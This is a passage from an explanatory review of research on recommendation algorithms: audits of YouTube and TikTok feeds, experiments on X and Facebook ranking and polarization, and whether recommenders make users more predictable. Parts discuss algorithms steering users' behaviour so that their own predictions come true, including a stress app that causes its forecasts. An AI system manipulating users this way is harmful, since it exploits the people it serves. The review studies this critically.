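The sidebar stopped reflecting a partisan history within about 30 moderate videos, but the homepage can take longer. When Hosseinmardi et al. gave bots a far-right history of 120 videos instead of 30, the sidebar adjusted just as fast, but the homepage took longer and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 moderate ones. This may explain an apparently conflicting result in *Accounting for Personalization in Personalization Algorithms* (Schellingerhout, Beraldo and Marx, 2023). In that study, 20 logged-in bots watched 15 videos each. Conspiracy videos quickly filled more of the homepage, and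 reversing this was harder than causing it. The study recorded only the homepage, and its bots watched few videos.

Audits that start from a viewing history can also miss what YouTube shows people who have none. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 12,000 sessions run without any history in YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign. Among the politicians recommended, those of the far left and far right were disproportionately visible from the start, and autoplay maintained the imbalance. Because the sessions had no real viewer, a viewer's preferences cannot directly explain this. But it may partly reflect how much these politicians post and how many other people watch them, rather than a bias towards extremes as such.

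### How quickly TikTok adapts

TikTok gives the algorithm more control, since its "For You" feed plays one recommended video after another. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) built bots and assigned each an interest in gaming, food or both. They used a language model to check whether each video's description and hashtags matched the bot's interest. If they did, the bot rewatched the video, liked it and followed its creator.

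| Bot's interest | Average number of videos before amplification began | Matching share of all videos |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 66 | 67% |
| Food | 140 | 52% |
| Both | 93 | 67% |

Amplification usually began within 200 videos, which someone skipping quickly could get through in a day or two. The variety of the feed then gradually declined, and bots whose feeds matched their interests most closely saw fewer new hashtags. Bots interested in both gaming and food responded to the two topics in the same way, but the researchers estimated that their feeds settled at about 49% gaming and 18% food.

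All of this narrowing is in the videos the bots were shown, and it may be faster than what most people experience. The bots responded to every matching video with three strong signals of interest, whereas real users engage with few of the videos TikTok shows them, according to Narayanan's figures.

Feeds can also narrow toward non-political content. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts for up to 16 days each. Some began by watching both cooking videos and videos on a divisive topic. Cooking videos soon dominated their feeds, even after the researchers had them watch another 25 videos on the divisive topic.

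Other accounts began with only the divisive topic, though they also watched any cooking videos that came up. Over 15 days, the eight accounts interested in climate change got a total of 6 videos on it, the eight interested in vaccines got 126, and the eight interested in the flat-earth theory got 735. Cooking eventually dominated the feeds of all three groups. But the eight accounts interested in US politics got 5,117 political videos, and after the first day politics made up 60% to 80% of their feeds.

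Popularity doesn't fully explain the difference, because vaccine and US politics hashtags were about equally popular. TikTok may be limiting topics that attract misinformation, but an outside audit can't confirm that.

The political accounts mostly saw videos from the side they had started with, and the balance didn't shift over time. Four accounts that watched both sides equally got mostly videos opposing the American right, and slightly more of them over time. Pecher and colleagues note that this may reflect events at the time, and that earlier audits had found TikTok favouring right-leaning content. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts*, a 2025 audit, found that recommendations moved quickly from videos about the South China Sea and Taiwan's election to entertainment.

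Such disagreements are hard to interpret because audits of TikTok are difficult to repeat. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) spent about nine person-months trying to reproduce earlier audits. One from more than three years before had found that following a creator influenced the feed most, while in the new tests, how long a bot watched a video mattered most. But the follow button didn't seem to work on TikTok's website even for ordinary accounts, and in some tests TikTok may have ignored the bots' likes. Changing only the measure of personalization could also produce completely different findings. A difference between two audits may therefore come from the algorithm, the videos available that month or the way the researchers built their bots.

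*Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.65 million videos from viewing histories that TikTok users donated. People spent much of each day's viewing on a few topics, but those topics changed often. Their feeds also became more individual over time instead of converging on whatever was trending.

This looks more like Nadia alternating between crime dramas and nature films than narrowing to one of them. In a separate part of the study, people rated short TikTok sessions and tended to prefer a change of topic. But the donated histories can't show whether the viewers' interests or TikTok's recommendations change first. People may tire of a subject and skip it until TikTok offers something else, or TikTok may introduce new subjects that people come to like.

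## Do ranking algorithms change political attitudes?

To test whether a feed changes people's opinions, researchers have to alter it for a random group of people and then survey them. In the largest early experiments of this kind, academics worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to change Facebook and Instagram feeds. They gave some users chronological feeds, removed reshared posts for others, and showed others less from like-minded sources. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the effects on polarization and other political attitudes as robustly null. Some later experiments have found effects, most of them small.

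Some of the experiments measure opinions on an issue, such as gun control, while others measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. Researchers usually measure this gap with a "feeling thermometer", on which 0 is cold and 100 is warm.

### More videos from one side

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a website that looked like YouTube and stocked it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. They recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments. In the first three, participants answered questions about the issue and came back about a week later to watch up to five videos. The researchers picked the first video. Liberals and conservatives always started with one from their own side, while moderates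 started with one from either side. After each video, participants chose the next from four suggestions. Some participants got three suggestions that took the same side as the video they had just watched and one that took the other side, while the rest got an even split.

The slanted suggestions changed what people watched. Compared with balanced suggestions, they raised the liberal share of videos chosen by liberals by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. But opinions changed little. The researchers measured them on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and their samples were large enough to reliably detect a shift of 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the experiment. The only significant shifts came in the third experiment, where slanted suggestions made conservatives 0.03 more conservative, and moderates who began with a conservative video 0.05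 more conservative. The slant had no detectable effect on affective polarization.

These results are fairly precise, but they come from a tiny difference in viewing. Participants chose at most four videos each, so a difference of 6 to 12 percentage points is a quarter to half of one video. It is therefore not very surprising that the experiments show little effect on people's opinions from watching about half a video more from their own side.

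The videos themselves could persuade people. Among moderates who got slanted suggestions, those who began with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who began with a liberal one. With balanced suggestions, the first video made no detectable difference. Perhaps the slanted suggestions reinforced the first video's effect and the balanced ones offset it.

The fourth experiment tested the idea that YouTube radicalizes viewers by showing them more and more extreme videos. Its 1,032 participants could not choose what to watch. Some saw a sequence of videos about the minimum wage that grew steadily more extreme, and others saw a sequence that stayed at the same level. Opinions at the end were about the same in both groups, although moderates moved modestly toward whichever side they had watched. Almost 90% of participants said they had learned something new.

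Participants in the first three experiments spent an average of 23 minutes on the site. Liu and colleagues point out that the median exposure in comparable experiments was 101 seconds, and that some of those experiments did change people's minds. This is a fair reply to the complaint that 23 minutes is too short to persuade anyone, but they acknowledge that they can't address the effects of years of viewing.

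In a longer experiment on YouTube itself, Haroon and colleagues nudged the recommendations of 2,142 frequent users towards balanced news for a month. According to Liu and colleagues, nudging can increase how much balanced news people watch, but here too it had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds, without the company's cooperation, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. In all, 4,965 people finished. Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects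 of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

Switching the algorithm on moved an index of attitudes to policy and current news by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off moved the index by 0.02, also in a conservative direction, which could easily be chance. If switching it off had fully reversed the effect of switching it on, the change would have been about −0.12. The p-value for the switch-off estimate implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, so the data rule out a full reversal within seven weeks.

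The raw answers show the same asymmetry.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican priorities, such as crime and immigration | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considers the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Holds an anti-Zelensky view | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
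| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

After seven weeks, people new to the algorithm gave much the same answers as people who had been using it all along. That comparison isn't randomized, and people who choose the chronological feed tend to be slightly older and more educated. But the result is what we would expect if the algorithm shifts people's views fairly quickly and the shift lasts.

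Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarization. The estimated effect of switching the algorithm on was −0.004 standard deviations on an index combining the two. This suggests that much of the algorithm's effect may have been on beliefs, such as how urgent a problem crime is, rather than on preferences. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views stayed largely the same. However, Gauthier and colleagues caution that their sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

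### Accounts that people kept following

Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry comes partly from the accounts people follow. They used a browser extension to record what some participants would see under each setting. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Posts from political activists were also more common in the algorithmic feed (27.3% against 21.5%), while posts from news organizations were much less common (11.3% against 26.7%).

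People who switched to the algorithm then started following some of the accounts it showed them. They followed a larger number of conservative activists than people who stayed on the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations (0.05 to 0.32). The number of liberal accounts they followed did not change significantly.

Suppose Priya uses the chronological feed, and 15 of every 100 posts she sees come from conservative accounts. She switches to the algorithmic feed, which shows her several conservative activists she had never heard of, and she follows them. Switching back won't restore her old feed, because the chronological feed will now include everything those activists post. Perhaps 24 of every 100 posts she sees will then come from conservative accounts.

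As in this example, seven weeks of the algorithm raised the conservative share of people's chronological feeds by an estimated 9 percentage points on average, or 60% (confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5 points). This increase is larger than the difference the algorithm directly produced between the two feeds. Someone who has used the algorithm for years has probably already followed the activists she likes, so switching it off wouldn't remove them from her feed.

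The same explanation may account for Meta's null result with chronological feeds, because people who had long used an algorithmic feed would still have followed the accounts they had found through it. Gauthier and colleagues add that people who left Facebook altogether in a 2018 experiment became less polarized. Unlike switching to a chronological feed, leaving cut them off from the accounts they followed.

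The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly, because no participant had the algorithm switched on and then off again. The evidence that the effect lasts comes from a different group, who were already using the algorithm when the experiment began. People who choose a chronological feed may care more about controlling what they see and react more strongly to being switched to an algorithmic one. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on age, education and other recorded characteristics, and the asymmetry remained, but they acknowledge that they can't adjust for personality. A better test would return people like Priya to the chronological feed for another seven weeks, remove the new accounts for a random half of them, and then ask about their opinions again.

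Even if the new accounts do explain the asymmetry, following them needn't reflect a new preference, since Priya hadn't heard of these activists before.

### Hostile posts and feelings about the other party

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed how much hostility people saw, instead of switching the whole algorithm on or off (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). They wrote a browser extension that reordered people's feeds on X as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as contempt for the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. The extension treated a post as hostile if it showed at least four of these signs. Before the reordering began, such posts made up about a tenth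 of what participants saw.

The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. For the first three days, the extension didn't change anyone's feed. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts lower in the feed for one group and added hostile posts that agreed with the user's politics for another. Each group had its own control group.

| | Change in hostile posts seen | Change in warmth toward the other party (95% interval) |
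|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | −91% | +2.11 degrees (0.15 to 4.06) |
| More hostile posts | +23% | −2.48 degrees (−4.79 to −0.17) |

Northeastern University, where one of the researchers works, also describes the effect in the published version as about 2 points in each direction. Both confidence intervals come close to zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. The two together are more convincing because the effects go in opposite directions, as the hypothesis predicts. Short surveys inside participants' feeds gave similar results, with a warming of 3.24 degrees and a cooling of 2.56. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

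Oddly, a 23% increase had as large an effect as a 91% decrease. The added posts may have been more powerful because they came from the user's own side. But the intervals are wide enough that the true effects could differ by a factor of four, as the changes in exposure did.

Some of the effects were brief. Seeing fewer hostile posts lowered anger by about 5 points out of 100 and sadness by about 4 while people were using X, and seeing more of them had the opposite effect. In the final survey, the day after the experiment ended, the emotions people reported did not differ significantly. Their feelings about the other party still did, but that survey can't show whether the difference lasted another week. Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of the effects to about three years of rising polarization in the United States, but the historical rise has persisted for decades.

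### Five other ways to rank a feed

Stray and colleagues tested whether changes of this kind can work over a longer period and on several platforms at once. Their browser extension altered the feeds of 9,386 Americans on Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 election. They assigned each participant at random to a control group or to one of five alternative rankings:

- **Bridging:** moves up posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
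- **Bridging without toxicity:** does the same, but also moves down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
- **Challenging stereotypes:** replaces some political posts with ones that defy expectations, such as a conservative praising a Democrat.
- **Diverse approval:** replaces posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model predicts both Republicans and Democrats would value.
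- **Added news:** inserts posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics, matched to topics the user already sees.

The study lasted six months, but the new rankings began only in September or October and the last survey was in January, so opinions had three to four months to change. The estimates also use a survey from the week before the election, when some of the rankings had been running for only a few weeks.

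Across all five rankings, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations (standard error 0.012, confidence interval about 0.004 to 0.05). The table shows the results for each ranking and the change in time people spent on Facebook and X. Participants averaged about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook and 3 on X, counting only the desktop use that the extension could record.

| Ranking | Change in polarization, in standard deviations (95% interval) | Facebook, minutes a day | X, minutes a day |
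|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging | −0.015 (−0.052 to 0.022) | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Bridging without toxicity | −0.042 (−0.075 to −0.009) | −0.37 | +0.48 |
| Challenging stereotypes | −0.020 (−0.057 to 0.017) | −0.46 | +0.36 |
| Diverse approval | −0.011 (−0.046 to 0.024) | +0.06 | −0.51 |
| Added news | −0.044 (−0.077 to −0.011) | −0.38 | +0.19 |

All five estimates point towards less polarization, but the evidence that any of the rankings worked is fairly weak. The study had ten primary outcomes. If the rankings affected none of them and the outcomes were independent, at least one would still look as strong as the polarization result about a fifth of the time. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although Stray and colleagues found no sign that the rankings affected who dropped out. They also found no significant effect on empathy for the other side, support for political violence, knowledge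 of the news or well-being.

On the feeling thermometer, the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees from an average of 40. On its own, this change falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Stray and colleagues call it similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found. But the 2.1 degrees are an increase in warmth toward the other party, whereas the 1.5 degrees also include cooling toward one's own. In Stray and colleagues' broader measures, warming to the other party and cooling toward one's own contributed about equally. If the same is true of the thermometer, people warmed to the other party by about 0.7 degrees.

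The overall effects on time spent are also uncertain. Stray and colleagues report that the five rankings together cut time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, and raised it on X by 0.32. These figures are almost identical to the ones they give for the two bridging rankings alone, and a simple average of the five rankings would give an increase on X of only about 0.13 minutes. The pooled figures may therefore be a mistake, and the results for each ranking are safer to use. Four of the five rankings raised time on X, so a less polarizing feed doesn't necessarily reduce engagement. However, people reported slightly worse experiences on social media overall, mainly because of the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes.

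### Why the results differ

One explanation is that the experiments changed different kinds of content and measured different kinds of attitudes. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain suggested that changing the ideological mix of a feed often does little, while changing the amount of animosity has a measurable effect. This fits the results for affective polarization, which didn't change when Liu and colleagues altered the ideological mix or when Meta demoted like-minded sources. When Piccardi and colleagues altered the amount of animosity, people's feelings about the other party changed.

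It doesn't fit X's own algorithm as well, because that algorithm changed the ideological mix and did affect opinions. Perhaps attitudes respond to what the added posts are about. More conservative posts about crime, Trump and Ukraine changed opinions on those subjects, and more posts attacking the other party changed feelings about that party. Party loyalty may be too strong to shift in a few weeks. But Piccardi and colleagues didn't report effects on policy opinions, so their experiment can't show whether hostile posts affect those too.

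The dose also varied between studies. It was half a video or less in Liu and colleagues' first three experiments. Piccardi and colleagues' participants had X open for an average of 44 minutes a day, and about a third of what they saw was political. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the average participant used X on a desktop computer for only about 3 minutes a day, and the extension couldn't change feeds on phones. This low exposure could explain why months of altered feeds had a smaller effect than a single week did in Piccardi and colleagues' study. Stray and colleagues also expect larger effects if a platform changed everyone's feed, because users would then influence one another.

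The smallest detected effect came from the longest experiment, but the experiments also differed in dose, content and participants, so we can't conclude that effects fade over time. To find out, researchers would have to apply one strong treatment and survey the same people after a week, a month and a year.

Prior exposure matters mainly when an experiment removes something. A chronological feed keeps showing people the accounts they already follow, including those they found through the algorithm. Piccardi and colleagues' extension pushed down hostile posts from every account, followed or not, so it could affect people who had used X for years. The experiment in which Meta demoted like-minded sources is harder to explain by prior exposure, because it did more than reorder posts. The type of content demoted may matter more there, since posts from like-minded sources aren't necessarily hostile.

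The added-news ranking lowered polarization by 0.044 standard deviations. Haroon and colleagues' similar experiment on YouTube found no detectable change, but with 2,142 participants it could easily have missed an effect that small, so the two results are compatible. An earlier study by Levy got Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets they disagreed with, which reduced polarization by 0.03 standard deviations, according to Stray and colleagues.

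### Did the new attitudes raise engagement?

Russell's argument requires that people with the new opinions were more valuable to the service and that the service changed their opinions for that reason, but none of these experiments shows either.

When Gauthier and colleagues switched on X's algorithm, users' opinions shifted and engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations (0.03 to 0.25). But posts in the algorithmic feed had, on average, nearly five times as many likes as posts in the chronological one. The more popular posts would probably have kept people on X longer even if their opinions had stayed the same.

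In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, people who saw more hostile posts felt colder toward the other party but didn't use X significantly more. They liked 5.5% of posts, compared with 4.5% in the control group, and reposted 1.1%, compared with 0.5%. Both differences could be due to chance. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than milder ones. An algorithm that maximizes engagement may therefore promote hostile posts along with other political posts.

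In the other experiments, too, engagement changed without a matching change in attitudes. In Liu and colleagues' third experiment, moderates who began with a liberal video watched for 7.3 more minutes when the suggestions were slanted, but their opinions didn't detectably change. In the first experiment, slanted suggestions cut viewing by 4.9 minutes among moderates who began with a conservative video. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, most of the rankings raised time on X while polarization, if anything, fell. This is weak evidence against the idea that X gains from having more polarized users, because the rankings changed both the users and the posts they saw, and the posts alone could have raised the time spent.

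To separate the two, researchers could show one group more hostile posts for several months and then give everyone the same feed. If the people who had become more hostile then clicked more, the change in attitude would be the likely cause, provided the researchers could rule out new follows and other habits.

Even that result wouldn't show that a deployed algorithm had learned to make people hostile. In three of these studies, the researchers designed the rankings themselves. Only Gauthier and colleagues tested an algorithm that a company had built for its own purposes, and its conservative tilt has simpler explanations. The posts it promoted were already popular, and an algorithm that simply promotes posts people are likely to engage with could produce the same tilt. Gauthier and colleagues also note that effects like these depend on what a platform's owner wants. Elon Musk's preferences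 can't be the whole explanation, though, since an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content years before he bought the company.

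## Do users become easier to predict?

The feed experiments measured what people thought, not how easy they were to predict. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigned people to a recommender and then tested whether they had become more predictable, even though the core of Russell's claim is that they do. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) quotes Russell and works out the statistics of the idea, but says it isn't trying to offer new evidence. According to *Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation* (2023), there has been "only a tiny amount of work" on the predictability of recommender systems.

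### Why rising accuracy proves little

Suppose a video service randomly gives half its new users a personalized feed and the other half an unpersonalized one. At first, a model correctly predicts 60% of choices in both groups. A year later, it correctly predicts 70% in the personalized group and 68% in the unpersonalized group. On each date, the service uses the same model for both groups, with the same amount of data per user.

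The service's predictions improved by 10 points overall, but they also improved by 8 points for people whom the personalized feed never influenced. Those 8 points must come from a better model, longer histories or something else that affected both groups. Only the other 2 points can come from changes in the users.

*Performative Prediction* (2023) gives a formula for this split. If φ is the old system and θ the new one, the error of the new system once it is running is

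Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))],

where D(φ) is how people behave under the old system and D(θ) is how they behave under the new one. In the example, with the unpersonalized feed as the old system, this is 32% + (30% − 32%) = 30%. Reducing the first term is called learning, and making the bracket negative is called steering. *Performative Power* (2022) points out that a firm that can steer people "towards more predictable behavior" can always do at least as well as one that only learns. That follows from the definitions, so it isn't evidence that any firm steers.

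Even the 2 points may not reflect a change in the users. If the model predicts that Lena will play jazz, and the service then puts jazz first and plays it automatically, the prediction will probably come true whether or not she likes jazz. Shmueli and Tafti warn that pushing behaviour towards its predicted value can make a poor model look accurate. Their extreme example is a stress-reduction app that makes its forecasts accurate by causing its predictions of high risk to come true.

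To rule this out, the service could end the year by showing everyone the same randomly ordered videos for two weeks. Researchers would train a fresh model for each group on the first week and test it on the second. The models need to be fresh because a year of personalized viewing contains different information from a year of unpersonalized viewing, even with the same number of clicks. For a 2-point gap to be twice its standard error, each group would need about 4,300 predictions, and more in practice because one person's choices aren't independent of each other.

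Users leaving can also distort the result. Suppose half the users are 80% predictable and half are 40% predictable, for an average of 60%. If half of the less predictable users quit, the average rises to 67% although nobody has changed. Something like this happened in Krueger and colleagues' simulation, where both the recommender's audience and that audience's interests changed. A model can also look more accurate on its current users than it would on other people. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a worst case in which an app's existing users fulfil its predictions while the wider population does the opposite.

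### Variety and predictability

Researchers can also try to estimate how predictable people are without relying on any one model. *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* (Xu, Ding and Li, 2026) defines predictability as the best accuracy any algorithm could reach with the data available. The paper estimates this limit from the entropy *S* of a user's next choice, given her earlier ones. The best possible accuracy is at least e^(−*S*), because a choice with entropy *S* is as uncertain as a choice among e^*S* equally likely options.

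The table applies this to three imaginary listeners who each choose among four genres.

| Listener | Entropy of genre shares | Entropy of next choice | e^(−*S*) | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 1.39 | 1.39 | 25% | 25% |
| Plays one genre 85% of the time, the others 5% each, in random order | 0.59 | 0.59 | 56% | 85% |
| Plays all four in strict rotation | 1.39 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

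A listener who rotates through genres in a fixed order, giving each equal time, is perfectly predictable even though their listening is as varied as possible. Most studies of diversity measure only the share of consumption that goes to each category, not the order, so a finding that people's consumption has narrowed doesn't establish that they have become easier to predict.

Estimates of predictability can also rise over time without any change in the user. Xu and colleagues found that more active users looked more predictable, partly because a longer history makes stable tastes easier to see. The older method of converting entropy into accuracy also produces estimates that depend on the size of the catalogue. When Xu and colleagues simulated users whose true predictability stayed the same and enlarged the catalogue, the older method's estimates rose well above the truth. On a service that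 adds videos every day, it could therefore show users becoming more predictable when they weren't. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review of the field, also describes systematic overestimation by this method.

### New readers of a Japanese newspaper

The closest thing to a measurement over users' time on a real service comes from the website of the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. In *Analysis and Modeling of Behavioral Changes in a News Service*, Sonoda, Toriumi and colleagues (2018) followed 1,037 people who joined in May 2017. They grouped articles into topics by shared readership and calculated the entropy of each person's reading across topics. Average entropy fell from 0.718 in early June to 0.619 in mid-July, although entropy rose for 355 readers.

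I don't think we can learn much about recommenders from this. The study had no comparison group, and Sonoda and colleagues describe the data as predating recommendation, though they suspect that the way the site ranked articles contributed. In their simulation of the service, diversity usually fell, but it fell less when the site recommended what similar readers had viewed than when it recommended nothing.

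The drop may not reflect narrower interests. The comparison doesn't adjust for how many articles each person read, and entropy is lower for people who read less. Someone who picks articles at random from four equally common topics has an expected entropy of 0.77 after three articles and 0.52 after two. If the new subscribers read a little less once the novelty wore off, their entropy would have fallen even if their interests had stayed the same.

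*Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation* cites less direct evidence, a study of shoppers' electronic purchases that found people less predictable in the short run than in the long run. This finding is about the time scale of the forecast. It may be hard to guess which shop someone will visit next but easy to guess where she will do most of her shopping this year, and neither fact means that shopping has made her more predictable.

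In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a simulation based on data from Amazon and Last.fm, each user's consumption became steadily more concentrated over 24 rounds. But concentration rose similarly whether users accepted recommendations rarely or often, so it isn't clear how much of the increase the recommendations caused.

### Are people with extreme views more predictable?

Russell also assumes that political extremists click more predictably than other people. Some researchers make a similar assumption, that extremists are easier to identify. *Perils and Challenges of Social Media and Election Manipulation Analysis* (2019), for instance, calls labelling far-left and far-right Twitter users "a relatively easier task" in passing.

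There is some evidence for that. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues (2017) asked 3,938 Twitter users to place themselves on a seven-point scale from very conservative to very liberal, and analysed 4.8 million of their tweets. The language of the two extreme groups differed most. A set of religious words best distinguished very conservative users from very liberal ones, with a correlation of 0.25 with ideology. For moderate conservatives and moderate liberals, the highest correlation for any word group was 0.12.

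Two groups at opposite ends of a scale are easier to tell apart than two groups near the middle, but this doesn't by itself make their members more predictable. Earlier programs classified Americans as liberal or conservative with up to 94.9% accuracy, but they were tested on people who had made their politics public, for example by using partisan hashtags. Accuracy dropped for people who didn't mention their politics. The first group may therefore have been easy to classify because they were open about their politics, not because their views were extreme.

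A service may also identify a viewer as far-right with certainty but be unable to predict whether she will watch a video about politics or one about fishing tonight.

Xu and colleagues found that people who chose popular items were more predictable than people with niche tastes, and that active users were more predictable than inactive ones. The first finding suggests that viewers of extremist videos should be harder to predict, because the videos are a niche product, but the second suggests that they should be easier to predict, because a few very heavy users do most of the viewing. The data come mostly from films, music, shopping and maths exercises, so they can't show which tendency is stronger in politics.

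This premise would be much easier to test than the rest of Russell's claim, because the test doesn't require changing anyone's preferences. With data like the survey answers and viewing records that Chen and colleagues collected, researchers could give a model equally long histories from moderates and extremists and check which group's next choices it predicts better.

### How Google measured what users learn

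Companies can detect gradual changes in their users when they design an experiment for it. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google did this for search advertising. The researchers wanted to know whether seeing bad ads makes people ignore ads in general, which they call "ads blindness", and whether good ads have the opposite effect.

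Running an A/B test for months isn't enough to detect a slow change in users, because an immediate difference between the versions can easily hide it. If version B shows different ads from version A, people will click on them at different rates from the first day. One solution is to treat both groups identically for a period afterwards. Any difference that remains must come from what they experienced before. But the company learns nothing until the experiment is over.

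Google's "cookie-cookie-day" design avoids this problem by using two groups that both see version B. A cookie is a small file that identifies a browser.

- **Fixed group:** the same cookies get version B every day.
- **Rotating group:** Google draws a new set of cookies each day from a large pool that normally gets version A, and shows them version B for that day only.

Suppose version B contains more misleading ads. On day 60, people in the rotating group click on 3.0% of the ads, and people in the fixed group click on 2.7%. The fixed group clicks less because it has learned over two months that the ads are often not worth clicking. The ads themselves can't explain the gap, since both groups see version B that day.

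Hohnhold and colleagues (2015) tracked ten changes to how many ads Google showed and how it ranked them. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. They attribute this shift to the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked, including the quality of the pages the ads led to.

Google acted on these findings by changing its ad-ranking formula in 2011 to account for an ad's long-term effect, and later by cutting the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Google was therefore choosing what to show people partly because of how it would change their later clicks. This is close to the second of the four claims in Russell's argument, except that engineers built the incentive in on purpose. But the change they wanted came from showing people better ads, and users may only have learned what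 to expect from an ad, while their tastes stayed the same.

The experiments didn't measure predictability either. Someone whose click rate rises from 1% to 3% has become more valuable to Google but slightly harder to predict, like Maya when she began clicking on more videos. Hohnhold and colleagues also measured learning only for whole groups, so we can't tell from their results whether any individual became easier to predict.

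### When the system learns too

Researchers could use the cookie-cookie-day design to compare how predictable the two groups are instead of how often they click. But the comparison works only if both groups see the same thing that day, and a personalized service shows them different things.

Suppose version B is a new music recommender. Lena is in the fixed group, so version B has learned from her reactions to its suggestions for two months. Someone in the rotating group gets version B for one day, with suggestions based on a history that version A produced. Lena may click more, and more predictably, because version B has learned more about her. The design would count this as a change in Lena. Giving both groups identical treatment afterwards has the same problem if the service keeps her history, which is why the test of lasting habits described earlier required deleting it.

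Ordinary A/B tests can err in the other direction, missing changes that a full launch would cause. In *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, Zheng and Zhao (2025), who work at the gaming platform Roblox, define this bias as the effect measured when a small share of users gets the new version, minus the effect if everyone got it. They argue that it usually favours the existing version.

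One cause is the shared training data that Sigerson and colleagues also mentioned. Suppose a service tests a new recommender on 1% of its users, and this recommender would gradually turn many people into chess fans. The service retrains the new model on logs from everyone, and 99% of those logs come from people who still get the old recommender and have no special interest in chess. The new model keeps learning that chess is a minor interest, so it recommends less of it than it would after a full launch. The test then shows little change in taste, even if a launch would cause a lot. Niche videos may also need a larger audience to catch on than a 1% test can provide.

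Zheng and Zhao describe two cases from practice. A new thumbnail format had no significant effect in tests before each of its two launches, but later analyses found an improvement both times. Changes to ranking formulas had small benefits in tests and larger ones after launch. Zheng and Zhao give no figures for either case, and other things may have changed between the test and the launch, so these cases are better as illustrations than as proof. Neither case involved measuring people's tastes.

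The cleanest remedy they suggest is to train each version only on data from its own users, with equal numbers in each group, though they warn that this can be prohibitively expensive. A cheaper option is to expand the test in stages, including one in which half the users get each version, and see whether the effect grows. Growth would suggest that the small test understated the effect, but it could come from the system or the available content as much as from the users.

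Some platforms already have part of what they would need to test whether users become easier to predict. Collis notes in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that companies such as Facebook measure the combined effect of many experiments by keeping long-term holdout groups, whose members get none of the changes being tested. To test Russell's claim, a company would have to withhold personalization itself from a group of users, perhaps for years.

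## Do creators reshape taste by making what algorithms reward?

A recommender could change people's tastes indirectly, even if they never follow its recommendations, by influencing what creators make. A holdout group can go without personalized recommendations for years, but its members still choose among videos that creators made with everyone else's feeds in mind. If creators have learned to make what the algorithm promotes, the algorithm has affected the holdout group too.

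For creators to reshape taste this way, three things have to happen. The algorithm has to reward some features of a song, video or post more than others, creators have to respond by supplying more of those features, and audiences have to come to like what creators supply. If only the last step fails, what people consume will change but their tastes won't, and they may enjoy it less.

### What ranking rewards

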